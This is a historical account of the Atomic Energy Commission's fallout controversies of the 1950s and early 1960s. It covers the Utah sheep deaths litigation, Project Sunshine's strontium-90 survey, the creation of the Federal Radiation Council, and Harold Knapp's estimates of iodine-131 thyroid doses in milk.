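On 13 January 1954 the investigators presented their results to the stockmen in the Cedar City firehouse. Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, took notes, which survive with the Atomic Energy Commission report. James Terrill of the Public Health Service later complained that Brower had wrongly attributed statements to him, so the notes record the arguments more reliably than they identify the speakers.

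Some of the questions concerned the weakest parts of the case. Someone asked how the officials knew the fallout levels in areas without roads. They answered that airplanes had surveyed those areas but that, as far as they knew, nobody had taken readings on the ground. A Public Health Service speaker admitted that they had no direct measurements for the period after 24 March beyond the fallout data. He said of extrapolating from experiments that "we just have to take it on faith". Terrill conceded that nobody had measured iodine in any dead sheep.

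A stockman asked whether radiation might disturb the body enough to kill an animal later. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian working at the AEC's Oak Ridge site, replied that radiation affects all species in much the same way and "doesn't pick out sheep". He argued that if radiation had killed the herds, people, horses and dogs would have died too. His argument was reasonable for radiation from outside the body but weaker for fallout on plants, which herders and dogs did not eat, though horses did.

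Two men recalled hearing an investigator say one sheep was "hotter than a $2 pistol". Trum called the remark unfortunate and said the amounts were tiny. When someone asked what had caused the injuries, Pearson answered, "We don't know what caused it."

Not everyone accepted malnutrition as the cause either. A sheepman from Parowan, Utah, said that his ewes had been "mutton fat" on the Nevada range during the 1952 tests, and that many of their lambs were then stillborn or abnormally small. This is one man's recollection of an earlier year, but malnutrition would not explain such lambs if the ewes were well fed.

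Holmes kept visiting the herds, and in April 1954 he saw sores in several of them, including some that had had no unusual deaths. Herders told him that bleeding mouths had appeared in March. The tests had ended nine months earlier, so fresh sores point to another cause. But Holmes also counted six air currents in one small valley, and he asked for radiation experts to survey the exact ranges where the sheep had grazed. When Brower passed on a rancher's request for a Geiger counter, an AEC official in Las Vegas wrote that radiation "of our making" outside the test site was "impossible", though he did not object to lending one.

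Meanwhile the state agricultural college proposed a study of sheep nutrition and asked the AEC for $25,000, about half the first year's cost. The college based its outline on the premise that research by the AEC and General Electric, which ran Hanford, seemed to have ruled out radiation. The state's health director, the college's own veterinarians and Holmes all objected that the study would not explain the 1953 losses. Holmes wrote that there was not much they could do about it. The AEC could influence which explanations scientists pursued by choosing which studies to fund.

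### *Bulloch v. United States*

The Bullochs sued in February 1955, and other owners filed similar suits. Trum acted as liaison for the government's defense. That March he asked Veenstra whether newer research had changed his mind, adding, "I shouldn't like to go into this thing divided within our own Corps." Trum then visited him in San Francisco.

On 7 April Veenstra defended his position in a letter that the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah later printed. He argued that the Hanford sheep had been healthy, unlike those on the range. He also argued that iodine-131 had made up only 0.1 percent of the radioactivity the sheep swallowed, and that their thyroid doses could have been several times the original estimate. He thought the dose to the bone marrow might matter more. *Some Further Considerations of Radiation Damage to Sheep from Fall-Out* made the same argument.

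Veenstra never mailed the letter, though a government lawyer received a copy by hand. On the same day he wrote another, giving up his opinion. He may have yielded to pressure, as Christensen later found. But Trum may also have partly persuaded him. In the unsent letter, Veenstra had already deferred to a large Oak Ridge study that Trum had just described to him, although he had not seen the data.

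The evidence of improper influence is stronger in Thompsett's case. In May, Trum sent him a "model letter" that withdrew his original conclusions and invited him to adjust the style. Thompsett signed it with minor changes. When the owners' lawyers asked in writing whether anyone in the investigation had disagreed with the report, the government answered that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees".

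Christensen tried the case in 1956. He found the AEC negligent because it had not warned the herders or tried to find out where the sheep were. But the owners also had to prove that radiation had harmed their animals. Veenstra testified for them, with little effect. Some of the country's best-informed experts said radiation could not possibly have been the cause, and Christensen believed that two of the three veterinarians who had first suspected it had changed their minds. He ruled for the government, although he said he was "not satisfied on the exact cause of these excessive losses".

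Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed new documents. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported that a House subcommittee concluded in 1980 that the AEC had "knowingly disregarded and suppressed evidence" linking the deaths to fallout. The owners went back to Christensen, who ruled in 1982 that the government had committed fraud on his court and ordered new trials.

Much of the 1982 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah concerned Leo Bustad's 1952 Hanford report on unborn lambs. When ewes ate 135 microcuries of iodine-131 a day, only one of six lambs could stand and nurse unaided. At 240 microcuries a day, four of nine lambs were stillborn, and the others averaged half the normal weight. Their mothers produced too little milk. Holmes had described similar symptoms in Utah. Yet in 1954 the AEC cited sheep that had stayed healthy on 480 microcuries a day,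 and published a comparison by Bustad, who saw no sign of radiation damage in the Utah animals.

Bustad explained that he had cited the lamb report in his footnotes, and that the AEC had asked him to address only premature lambing. Christensen was not satisfied. Only about 20 of the lambs were premature, and more than 2,300 had died after a normal pregnancy.

The lamb report was relevant, but it did not prove the owners' case. The AEC's test sheep had received 80,000 reps from 480 microcuries a day for 43 days. The shortest exposure for which Bustad reported such effects was 135 microcuries a day for two months. At the same dose per microcurie, that would give a ewe's thyroid about 31,000 reps, some fifteen times the AEC's maximum estimate for the Utah sheep. The report would help the owners only if the AEC's estimate was far too low, or if hungry sheep on the range were much more vulnerable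 than Hanford's.

Christensen also found that the government had put improper pressure on witnesses, answered written questions evasively, and claimed more certainty about the doses than it had. He thought the officials had wanted to keep judges and public opinion from obstructing weapons tests, and he found no conspiracy in high places or motive of personal gain. He did not conclude that radiation had killed the sheep.

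A three-judge panel of the Tenth Circuit reversed Christensen in 1983, and the full court did so again in 1985. Judge Seth, who wrote both opinions, thought the owners had simply lost a case they could have argued differently. They had received the veterinarians' early reports before the trial and could have questioned everyone involved. Seth wrote that the Hanford data were public by 1953, although Christensen had found that Bustad did not publish the complete lamb results until 1957. Seth also accepted the experts' explanation that iodine harmed newborn lambs at Hanford when the ewes' thyroids were failing, whereas the Utah ewes had normal thyroids.

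Seth defined fraud on the court narrowly, as corruption of the judicial process itself. Withholding evidence from an opponent, or even perjury, did not qualify. He could have stopped there, but he added that the owners had not proved "any other kind of fraud." He relied partly on the surviving witnesses, who denied that anyone had pressured them. Thompsett and Holmes were dead, and Seth did not discuss the model letter. He also wrote that the government had only revised its dose estimates upward. But Christensen had quoted a note from one of the mapmakers, who wanted to change a 10-roentgen spot to 5. The mapmaker had readings to support either figure but trusted the lower one more.

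Two of the seven judges dissented. One was McKay, who reluctantly joined the decision in *Allen* two years later. He objected that the Tenth Circuit had never before overturned a trial judge's decision to grant a new trial under this rule, and that the trial judge in this case had been ruling on a fraud against his own court.

Although Seth had good reasons for protecting a judgment nearly thirty years old, the model letter is hard to defend. Trum was entitled to argue with Thompsett, but drafting the retraction for him went well beyond a scientific dispute, particularly when the government was preparing to rely on Thompsett's change of mind. The government made the original opinions look freely abandoned, though it did not suppress them completely, since the owners' lawyers knew about them.

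### Knapp's recalculation

Harold Knapp, the former AEC scientist, reworked the doses for the congressional inquiry. He concluded in *Sheep Deaths in Utah and Nevada Following the 1953 Nuclear Tests* (1979) and in later testimony that fallout had caused the deaths. He estimated that the thyroids of unborn lambs had received 20,000 to 40,000 rads, ten to twenty times the AEC's maximum for adult sheep. Bustad had found that late in pregnancy the concentration of iodine in a fetal thyroid could reach two or three times the mother's. That explains part of the difference, and the rest must come from Knapp's assumptions about how much fallout the ewes had eaten.

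Knapp added a route of exposure that the AEC had left out of its report. A grazing sheep swallows fallout with its food. Much of the material passes through without entering the blood, but its beta particles irradiate the gut wall on the way. Knapp estimated this dose at 1,500 to 6,000 rads in adult sheep whose external dose was only about 4 rads. The resulting gut injury would not show up in the thyroid and could occur without skin burns. It could also kill adult ewes, whose deaths the lamb study did not explain.

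Trum told the stockmen in 1954 that investigators had fed sheep with dust from close to the test site, in heavier concentrations than on the range. But they had done so "a long time after" the explosions, when most of the short-lived radioactivity would have decayed, so the experiment could not reproduce what sheep swallowed in the first days after Nancy.

Two other scientists, Anspaugh of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory and Murphy of the Battelle Memorial Institute, made their own estimates and supported the government's position that the doses had been limited. They did not dispute Knapp's formula, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, but rejected the values he put into it. They used radiation measurements recorded in 1953 in the areas where the owners said the sheep had been. Their estimates were therefore closer to the recorded evidence, but had the gaps that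 the stockmen had asked about in the firehouse. Neither man addressed whether fallout had killed the sheep.

Christensen left the choice between these estimates to a new trial, which the appeal prevented. By then the physical evidence was gone and, as the Tenth Circuit noted, Knapp himself had acknowledged that further study would accomplish nothing.

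## Strontium-90 and who should set radiation limits

The people and sheep of southern Utah lived within a few hundred miles of the explosions, but hydrogen bombs threw debris so high that it could come down years later on almost any country. In March 1954, an American test contaminated the Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon* and made fallout a world issue. Charles Dunham, who directed the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine in the later 1950s, admitted in the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Second Interdisciplinary Conference on Selected Effects of a General War* (1969) that he had no "real feel" for fallout before that test.

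From then on the AEC had to defend very small doses to everyone as well as larger doses to a few towns. Most of the argument was about strontium-90, and by 1959 it had turned to whether the AEC should be judging the risks of fallout at all.

### From the stratosphere to bone

Debris from a smaller bomb stays in the lower atmosphere, and about half of it reaches the ground within three weeks, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Report on Project Gabriel* (1954). The cloud from a very large bomb rises into the stratosphere, above the rain, and comes down much more slowly, but in 1954 the AEC's scientists had "essentially no information" on the rate.

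Strontium is chemically so similar to calcium that plants take it up through their roots, cows pass it into their milk, and people build it into their bones. But living things prefer calcium. The AEC's scientists estimated that the ratio of strontium to calcium fell by half between soil and plant, to a sixth between a cow's feed and her milk, and by half again between food and bone. Americans got about three-quarters of their calcium from milk and the rest from plants, so the ratio in their bones should eventually be

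(0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 1/2 × 1/6) × 1/2 ≈ 0.09,

or roughly a tenth of the ratio in the soil. The cow was therefore a partial filter, although milk was the food that worried parents most. On the same factors, someone who got all their calcium from plants would end up with a quarter of the soil's ratio, more than two and a half times as much as an American. Reassuring figures for Americans could not simply be applied to countries where people drank little milk.

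Strontium-90 could also enter plants more quickly, by landing on their leaves. Alfalfa from the Chicago area in September 1953 contained nearly as much strontium-90, relative to its calcium, as the top inch of soil beneath it. Uptake through the roots could not easily account for that much, so the scientists concluded that most of it had landed directly on the leaves. Leaves catch only what is falling at the time, while roots draw on everything that has built up in the soil. The AEC's scientists noted that high readings soon after a test might therefore exaggerate the long-term danger. Contamination through the leaves also depended on the rate of fallout, which mattered a good deal in 1959.

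### Project Sunshine

In a 1949 analysis for the AEC, Nicholas Smith of the Oak Ridge laboratory concluded that strontium-90 was by far the most hazardous component of long-range fallout from a nuclear war. His calculations depended on many uncertain assumptions. In the summer of 1953 a conference at the RAND Corporation, a military research organization, recommended checking them by measuring the strontium-90 that past explosions had spread around the world. The AEC called this survey Project Sunshine.

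Libby's laboratory at the University of Chicago, Laurence Kulp's at Columbia University and the AEC's own laboratory in New York analyzed soil, alfalfa, rain, cheese, animal bones and human bones for strontium-90. Some samples came from about twenty foreign countries. A separate network of about 150 stations caught falling debris on one-foot-square sheets of gummed paper. The soil around Chicago contained about five times as much strontium-90 as estimated from the papers. The papers might have caught only a fifth of what fell, or there might have been some other error. At several other sites, the soil contained only one to two times the estimated amount.

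The scientists reported their results in "sunshine units". One unit was a millionth of a microcurie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, about a thousandth of the limit then permitted in an adult skeleton. Milk and cheese measured one or two units. The bones of stillborn babies in Chicago averaged 0.14 units, about one seven-thousandth of the limit.

The figure was very low, but stillborn babies had never drunk milk. Strontium had reached their bones through their mothers, and the AEC's scientists thought the placenta had probably blocked some of it. The measurements were better evidence of pregnant women's exposure than of how much strontium would build up in a growing child.

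The limit was based on a small group of people who had radium in their bodies. None of the thirteen with the lowest amounts had shown symptoms after 18 to 30 years. Scientists assumed from animal experiments that strontium-90 was a tenth as dangerous as radium, and estimated that an adult could safely carry one microcurie. The lack of symptoms was sensible evidence against a large risk, but a group of thirteen would probably have included no cases of bone cancer even if one person in a hundred developed it at that level.

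The AEC kept the existence of the worldwide survey secret. There was some military reason for this, since the survey was meant to estimate the effects of a nuclear war, but it hampered the science. According to the Atomic Energy Commission report, secrecy limited the scientists' freedom to obtain suitable combinations of foreign samples. Secrecy also led officials to mislead the doctors who supplied human tissue by telling them the study was about natural radioactivity. The Deseret News' *Skulduggery used to collect human tissue for fallout tests* reports that Robert Dudley of the AEC's biophysics branch defended this story in December 1953 as "merely incomplete, not false", because the laboratories were also measuring radium in many samples.

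The project was short of human remains. Some American states required a family's approval before anyone took them, and the scientists could not openly ask for bones without revealing the project. The Houston Press reported that Libby said at a 1955 meeting, perhaps jokingly, that anyone who knew "how to do a good job of body snatching" would be serving their country. ABC News' *World Wakes Up to Horrific Scientific History*, citing government documents, reported that the project eventually gathered more than 1,500 bodies, many of them babies, from half a dozen countries.

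The AEC deceived people about Project Sunshine's existence and its use of bodies. The project is a poor example of a suppressed danger, since its early results showed low levels of strontium-90. Even so, the AEC's reassurances later rested partly on measurements whose origin it had lied about.

### Libby's case for testing

Libby joined the AEC as a commissioner in 1954 and became its main spokesman on fallout. By 1957 he was the only scientist among the commissioners. He had run one of the three laboratories that measured strontium-90, and he now interpreted the results for the public while sharing responsibility for the weapons program. In the spring of 1957 he answered Albert Schweitzer's public appeal about fallout, then defended the AEC before a Joint Committee subcommittee led by Chet Holifield.

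Libby argued that the hazards were "relatively small" and that Americans received far more radiation from nature. He believed weapons were changing so fast that the United States could not stop testing without a disarmament agreement. He said the important question was whether the risks were tolerable, and that answering it called for political and social judgment as well as science.

Outside scientists supported much of his case. In 1955 Strauss had asked the National Academy of Sciences to study radiation, and the Rockefeller Foundation had paid for the work. More than a hundred scientists took part, and they reported in 1956 that fallout doses so far were small compared with those from X-rays and natural sources. A British study published at the same time reached similar conclusions. But the Academy's report warned against letting fallout rise to more serious levels, and it said of the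 genetic effects of radiation exposures that "they are all bad". Dunham privately thought the AEC could "without too much effort live with" everything in the report.

A. H. Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, reminded the subcommittee that tiny individual risks add up across a large population. He also rejected the AEC's comparisons with driving or swimming, because people choose those risks but had no choice about fallout. The comparison with natural radiation is also weak because, on the linear model, natural radiation causes some cancers too, and adding a little to it causes a few more.

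A government estimate from 1962 shows how both sides could be right. The Federal Radiation Council, which President Eisenhower had set up three years earlier, attributed forty of the country's 1.7 million annual deaths to leukemia or cancer caused by fallout, as Mazuzan and Walker report. The United States then had about 185 million people, so the average person's risk was less than one in four million a year. Almost anyone would call that negligible, but at the same rate fallout would have killed about 650 of the world's three billion people each year. The actual rate might have been lower farther south, where fallout was lighter, or higher where people got their calcium from plants. The Council also expected fallout to cause 110 serious birth defects in the United States over thirty years.

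Libby could have accepted these figures and still defended the tests. If a nuclear war would have killed ten million Americans, and testing reduced the chance of such a war by one in 100,000 a year, testing would have saved a hundred American lives a year on average, more than twice as many as fallout took. This is a serious argument, and the strongest one for testing, but nobody could measure so small a change in the chance of war, and testing might have made war more likely by speeding up the arms race. The argument also does not justify the deaths of people in other countries, who had no say in the decision, unless the tests protected them too.

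Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, wanted the government to make roughly this argument in public. He criticized its "prolonged official reluctance" to acknowledge that small doses did harm. He told the subcommittee that the only defensible course was to admit the damage and then weigh it against the alternatives to testing. He did not ask the AEC to stop the tests.

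AEC officials often did the reverse. The physicist and writer Ralph Lapp reminded the subcommittee that in 1955 one AEC spokesman had said fallout would have to increase "by a million" to cause harm. The same year, Libby had said that exposure could be fifteen thousand times greater without endangering the health of those exposed. Libby's figure was optimistic but arguable. Fifteen thousand times the concentration of strontium-90 that the AEC had measured in the Chicago babies would put about 2 microcuries in an adult's skeleton, which was twice what the AEC's scientists considered safe but less than half the level at which they expected visible changes in bone.

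A million times the babies' concentration would be about 140 microcuries. In 1954 the AEC's scientists had estimated that somewhere between 50 and 200 microcuries might, within twenty years, kill half the people who carried it. The spokesman may have been thinking only of gamma rays, but if so he left out the hazard that his own agency considered most important.

Lapp also cited an AEC official's 1957 claim that the tests did not have "the slightest possible effect" on people. The scientists at the hearings disagreed about whether there was a dose too low to cause cancer, and nobody had the evidence to settle it. But they agreed that any dose could cause genetic damage, so the official's claim was wrong even if low doses did not cause cancer.

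Several witnesses also praised the AEC for publishing useful data and for funding research without pressing scientists to support its position. Its main failing in these years was to choose the most comforting interpretation of incomplete evidence and state it too confidently. It also concentrated on the fallout already in the environment and said less about what would happen if testing continued. In February 1961, after the AEC had told the public for years that the hazard was slight, Dunham told President Kennedy that if testing had continued at the 1958 rate, "civilized man would have been in trouble". Mazuzan and Walker note that neither he nor any other AEC spokesman had ever said so publicly.

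### How long debris stayed in the stratosphere

Eisenhower suspended American tests from the end of October 1958. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union hurried to finish their test series before the suspension began, but the Soviet Union fired its last shots in early November. By early 1959 the concentration of strontium-90 in New York City's soil was seven times as high as in 1954. Some samples of Minnesota wheat exceeded the recommended limit. Libby told the Joint Committee in February that the AEC was "very concerned" about the wheat, though he and his colleagues said the average levels were not dangerous.

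On 21 March Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, released two letters that had been secret until recently. General Herbert Loper of the Defense Department had told the committee that debris returned from the stratosphere within about two years, not the seven the AEC had estimated. He added that strontium-90 was more concentrated on the ground in the United States than anywhere else. Libby had replied that seven years was probably wrong but that Loper's data implied four years, not two. He also doubted that the United States was receiving more than its share.

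Anderson accused both agencies of suppressing information. He pointed out that radioactive debris that came down sooner had less time to decay before it reached people. This mattered for short-lived substances but made little difference for strontium-90, since about 95 percent of it remains after two years and about 85 percent after seven.

The stronger objection was that strontium-90 would reach the ground faster. If we simplify by assuming that the stratosphere loses a constant proportion of its debris each year, 13 percent comes down in the first year when the average stay is seven years, 22 percent when it is four, and 39 percent when it is two. On Loper's estimate, people would face about three times as much fresh fallout in the first year as on the AEC's old one, and leaves would catch more of it. Libby insisted that the difference barely affected the hazard. He was nearly right about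 the total that would eventually fall, but wrong about the amount that would land on crops in 1959.

Libby had recently given a speech blaming Soviet tests for the high fallout, without mentioning Loper's estimate. When Anderson asked why he had left it out, Libby said the Defense Department's data had still been classified and that he disagreed with its conclusions. John McCone, who had succeeded Strauss as AEC chairman in 1958, gave similar reasons. Eisenhower said officials had held the letters back because the findings were preliminary. Even after the Defense Department removed the military secrets from his letter, Loper asked Anderson to keep it confidential because the results were not definitive.

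The evidence shows that the Defense Department's estimate was disputed and delayed, but not that officials suppressed it. The AEC had a weaker excuse for secrecy about its own estimate. Libby's doubts about Loper's two-year figure were a reason to be careful with it, but he had also concluded that the AEC's seven-year figure was probably wrong, and his letter admitting this was secret too. The AEC could have said publicly that its estimate was too long and that scientists disagreed about the right one.

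The Defense Department wanted better weapons at least as much as the AEC did, yet it produced the more alarming estimate, so a simple conflict-of-interest explanation does not fit this episode very well. An agency's interests may affect how it presents a finding more than what its scientists find.

McCone promised not to tolerate suppression and ordered a review of the AEC's secret fallout records. The AEC then released what it could, including figures for the fission energy of American, British and Soviet explosions since 1945. At new hearings in May, the Defense Department stood by its estimate that debris stayed in the stratosphere for two years or less. Libby still disagreed, but accepted that debris from the Soviet tests in the Arctic had come down unusually quickly. By then most experts also agreed that fallout was concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere. Lester Machta of the Weather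 Bureau had tentatively suggested this in 1957, and Libby had questioned it.

### The Federal Radiation Council

Walter Selove, a physicist representing the Federation of American Scientists, told the 1957 hearings that an agency responsible for both building weapons and assessing fallout would tend to understate the danger. He wanted an independent group of scientists to assess fallout instead. Holifield wrote afterwards that the AEC seemed to have a party line on fallout: "play it down". He explained that an unfavorable judgment on testing could conflict with the agency's primary mission.

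Five days after Anderson released the letters, a committee advising the Public Health Service recommended giving the Service "ultimate authority" over radiation safety. The committee's report dealt with civilian uses, not weapons tests, and called it "unwise" for one agency to promote and regulate the same technology. The chairman, Russell Morgan, had criticized the AEC more sharply in an earlier draft but softened the language after colleagues objected. The Service stood to gain from the recommendations, which also called for spending about $50 million on its radiation work over five years.

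Holifield had earlier supported giving the Service this role, but at the May hearings he said that Congress was much more willing to fund defense than civilian agencies. A health agency might be more independent than the AEC but have less money for measurements.

The dispute also reached the NCRP, the group of private experts on whom the AEC relied. In 1959 its international counterpart proposed limits for most radioactive substances inside the body that were thirty times lower for whole populations than for workers. Some American milk already contained more strontium-90 than this would allow. In April the NCRP published its own report, which set no limit for whole populations and doubled the amount of strontium-90 allowed in workers' bodies. The *Washington Post*'s science reporter wrote that the NCRP was protecting the weapons program. Mazuzan and Walker found that the AEC had not influenced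 the decision, and that an AEC staff member even suggested to McCone that the new value might be less valid than the old one. The international body had also doubled the limit for workers, to match its treatment of similar substances. But the NCRP's ties to the AEC gave people an understandable reason to be suspicious.

Eisenhower asked his budget director, Maurice Stans, to work with McCone and Arthur Flemming, the secretary of health, education, and welfare, to recommend a better arrangement. McCone therefore helped to design the remedy even though he headed the agency accused of a conflict of interest. Stans's staff agreed that the accusation made some change necessary to restore public confidence, but they did not want to give control to the Public Health Service, because that would leave the future of radiation to "officials whose major mission and experience is public health". They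 evidently wanted the people who set radiation limits to care about radiation's uses as well as its dangers, which was also the argument usually made in defense of the AEC.

On 14 August 1959 Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council to advise him on radiation standards for the whole government. After Congress gave it a legal basis in September, its members were the secretaries of defense, commerce, labor, and health, education, and welfare, and the chairman of the AEC. The Defense Department and the AEC, which were responsible for nuclear weapons, thus held two of the five seats.

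| Function | Before August 1959 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| General radiation standards | NCRP recommended limits; agencies chose whether to adopt them | Council advised the President, who issued guidance |
| Detailed rules | Each agency, within its own area | Unchanged |
| Analyzing fallout data and explaining it to the public | Mainly the AEC | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare |
| Testing weapons and licensing reactors | AEC | Unchanged |

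Stans's staff considered making the President's guidance legally binding but decided against it. McCone told his own staff that the reform would have "no effect on any activities presently being undertaken by AEC".

The Council began with one full-time employee and relied heavily on the NCRP's experts. Its first recommendations, in 1960, repeated the existing limits for external radiation, including a population average of one-thirtieth of the workers' limit, or about 0.17 rem a year. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin would later fight the AEC over that average. The Council replaced the term "maximum permissible dose" with "radiation protection guide" to make clear that the number did not separate safe doses from harmful ones. It also refused to let the Joint Committee see its documents, claiming executive privilege. Congress had required the AEC to keep that committee fully informed, so the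 new arrangement was less open than the old one in this respect.

The larger change was that the Public Health Service took over the public announcements on fallout. It too said that existing levels were not a major health hazard. This is some evidence that the AEC's central claim did not come only from its interest in testing, but it is not conclusive, because the Service belonged to the same administration and relied on many of the same experts. The Council's estimate of forty deaths a year was a more definite improvement. It was the first official statement to give the public a rough number of people fallout would harm. The AEC had called the risk small for years without giving such a number.

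The Council had much less effect on the AEC's freedom to test. It said its guides applied to "normal peacetime operations" and left unclear whether these included weapons tests. When officials had to decide in 1962, the AEC argued that the guides should not apply to fallout, because judging the need for weapons tests differed from judging peaceful uses. The Council largely agreed.

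## Iodine-131 in milk

*Thyroid Irradiation in Utah Infants Exposed to Iodine 131* (Mays, 1966) reports that nobody measured iodine-131 in milk during the Nevada tests of 1951, 1952, 1953 and 1955. The AEC had looked for the isotope in the thyroids of Utah sheep, but its dose estimates for people near the test site came almost entirely from gamma readings. In 1962 and 1963, Harold Knapp of the Fallout Studies Branch in the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine calculated that these estimates had missed most of the radiation that some young children received.

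### From pasture to thyroid

Fallout settles on grass, and a grazing cow swallows it as she feeds over a wide area each day. Some of the iodine-131 passes into her milk within hours. The thyroid uses iodine to make hormones and absorbs the radioactive form as readily as the ordinary one, so roughly 30 percent of the iodine-131 that a child swallows collects in the gland.

An infant's thyroid weighs about 2 grams and an adult's about 20. Dose is the energy absorbed per gram of tissue, so the same glass of milk gives the infant's thyroid about ten times the dose. Mays estimated the dose at 17 rads for each microcurie a one-year-old swallowed and 1.7 rads for an adult.

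A gamma meter gives little hint of this, because it responds to all the gamma-emitting debris on the ground. Iodine-131 should account for only about 0.2 percent of the debris's beta activity after six hours and 1 percent after a day. Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, worked through an example. Suppose that fallout arrives twelve hours after an explosion and a meter then reads 1 milliroentgen an hour. At the usual rate of fading, the total dose to someone who stayed outdoors forever would be about five times the reading multiplied by the hours since the explosion:

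5 × 12 × 1 = 60 milliroentgens.

Knapp halved this dose to about 0.03 rad for people who spent time indoors. He estimated that the same fallout would give a one-year-old who drank a liter of local milk a day a thyroid dose of 1.6 to 7.4 rads, or 50 to 250 times as much.

The meter could also miss contaminated milk. Natural radiation around the site averaged about 0.025 milliroentgen an hour, and monitors in the field could not reliably detect an increase of less than 0.01. Four days after a shot, an increase that small could mean 1,000 to 5,000 picocuries of iodine-131 in each liter of milk. (A picocurie is a millionth of a microcurie.) The Public Health Service's ordinary milk tests could detect levels at least fifty times lower, but they required milk samples to be collected.

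The AEC's rules gave monitors little reason to test milk. Gordon Dunning's 1955 safety criteria called for sampling food, water and air where the theoretical outdoor gamma dose exceeded 10 roentgens (extracts survive alongside a letter to Knapp from the Utah Department of Health, 1963). The actual external dose at that threshold would have been about 5 roentgens. By Knapp's ratio, infants there could have received 250 to 1,250 rads to the thyroid before the rule required anyone to test the milk.

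Dunning knew that iodine collected in the thyroid. His 1957 draft of *Criteria for Establishing Short Term Permissible Ingestion of Fallout Material* listed the thyroid, the gut and the bones as the organs that should determine how much fallout people could safely eat. Knapp contributed a way to estimate the thyroid dose from gamma readings, which the AEC had for both earlier and recent tests.

### Contaminated milk in 1962

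Robert Pendleton, a biologist at the University of Utah, was the first to find that the 1962 Nevada tests would contaminate Utah's milk significantly. Iodine levels exceeded the Federal Radiation Council's guide. After Pendleton pressed for action, the state health department recommended moving cows from the most contaminated pastures to stored feed and keeping the worst of the milk off the fresh market. Iodine-131 decays so quickly that hay or cheese loses most of it after a few weeks in storage. Mays called the recommendations the first official attempt in the United States to keep people from consuming food contaminated by fallout.

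Much of the contamination came from Small Boy, a low-yield device that the AEC exploded on a ten-foot wooden tower on 14 July 1962. Monitors from the Off-Site Radiological Safety Organization never found more than 9,000 picocuries per liter of milk. Knapp thought levels had reached 200,000 in some rural areas east of Salt Lake City, and perhaps two to four times that.

The health department's letter to Knapp shows how monitors could have missed such high levels. On 13 August an inspector took a gallon of milk from a tanker in Salt Lake City. The laboratory in Las Vegas found about 2,300 picocuries per liter, a month after the explosion and in milk blended from several farms. State and federal officials then visited seven farms that they believed had filled the tanker. They collected milk from four and asked the other three to send samples. The department's records contained only two results,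 30 and 150 picocuries per liter, both too low to explain the tanker's reading. The officials later realized that they had probably visited the wrong farms. On the more likely route, around Altamont and Altonah, inspectors had sampled just two producers, whose milk was also not radioactive enough. The department concluded that at least one of the other thirteen producers on that route must have had extremely high levels, but it had no measurements from any of them.

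A rough calculation supports Knapp's suspicion. If iodine in the tanker's blended milk had been halving every five days since a peak around 19 July, the milk would have contained about 75,000 picocuries per liter then. Milk from the most contaminated farm would have contained more.

Knapp also criticized the monitoring after two other shots that year, Sedan and Des Moines. (Des Moines had unexpectedly vented debris into the air.) He concluded that monitors had reached isolated family cows too late, and had checked too few of them, to detect milk with between 10,000 and 100,000 picocuries per liter. He wanted the AEC to list every family cow and dairy herd within 150 miles of the site, survey from the air for unexpected hot spots, and give monitors portable instruments for testing milk. He also wanted officials to tell owners how contaminated their milk might become wherever the gamma rate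 a day after a shot exceeded 0.2 milliroentgen an hour.

### Knapp's method

The method starts with r₀, the gamma rate three feet above an open field 24 hours after the explosion, in milliroentgens an hour. Knapp excluded the effect of the passing cloud, which could briefly raise a reading to about ten times the rate from debris on the ground. If the only reading was taken at another time, he converted it to a 24-hour value by assuming that the rate fell as t^−1.2, where t is the time since the explosion.

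He then compared r₀ with the highest level of iodine-131 in local milk. Small Boy gave him five places with usable measurements of both:

| Place | Peak iodine-131 in milk, in picocuries per liter, for each unit of r₀ |
|---|---|
| Alamo, Nevada | 25,000 |
| Kamas, Utah | 53,000 |
| Oakley, Utah | 59,000 |
| Snyderville, Utah | 67,000 |
| Caliente, Nevada | 92,600 |

The corresponding figures for three ranches after Sedan ran from 18,200 to 120,000, but Knapp considered them less reliable. He settled on a range of 25,000 to 100,000 times r₀.

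The iodine-131 level in milk reached about 70 percent of its peak by the end of the first day after fallout arrived, and peaked after four days. It then typically halved every 4 to 5.5 days, faster than iodine-131's radioactive half-life of eight days, because wind and rain also remove iodine from grass.

To turn the milk level into a thyroid dose, Knapp used the formula

dose in rads = 1.71 × 10⁻⁴ × L × T × f × I₀ ÷ M.

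L is the liters of milk a child drinks each day, T is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to halve, f is the fraction of swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, and M is the gland's weight in grams. I₀ is a hypothetical starting level, which Knapp obtained by extending the later decline back to two days after the fallout arrived. When T is five days, the actual peak is about three-quarters of I₀.

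The exponent is hard to read in the library's scan, but 10⁻⁴ reproduces Knapp's results. For milk that peaks at 200,000 picocuries per liter, I₀ is about 267,000. With a liter of milk a day, a five-day halving time, 30 percent uptake and a 2-gram thyroid, the formula gives 34 rads, the figure in his draft. It also gives nearly 18 rads for each microcurie swallowed, close to Mays's figure of 17.

The calculated infant thyroid dose ranges from 3.6 rads per unit of r₀, using the lowest milk level and a four-day halving time, to 18 rads per unit, using the highest level and a 5.5-day halving time.

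### St. George after Harry

Knapp applied his method to the Harry shot of May 1953. The AEC's records gave a gamma rate of 16 milliroentgens an hour in the area that supplied St. George with milk, 36 hours after the explosion. On his decay rule, the rate at 24 hours would have been

16 × (36 ÷ 24)^1.2 ≈ 26 milliroentgens an hour.

Knapp multiplied 27 by 25,000 and by 100,000 to estimate peak milk levels of 675,000 to 2,700,000 picocuries per liter, or 75 to 300 times the highest level that the monitors had measured in 1962.

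Knapp's March draft contains a mistake in the infant thyroid doses. It gives a range of 76 to 380 rads, but multiplying 3.6 and 18 by his r₀ of 27 gives about 97 and 486. The printed doses would fit an r₀ of about 21, so Knapp may have revised r₀ and forgotten to recalculate them. The error made his result look less alarming. By June he had changed the range to 120–440 rads.

Two other estimates appeared at about the same time, one from the St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information and one from Charles Mays, a University of Utah physicist whose laboratory the AEC supported. Mays wrote that all three had worked independently.

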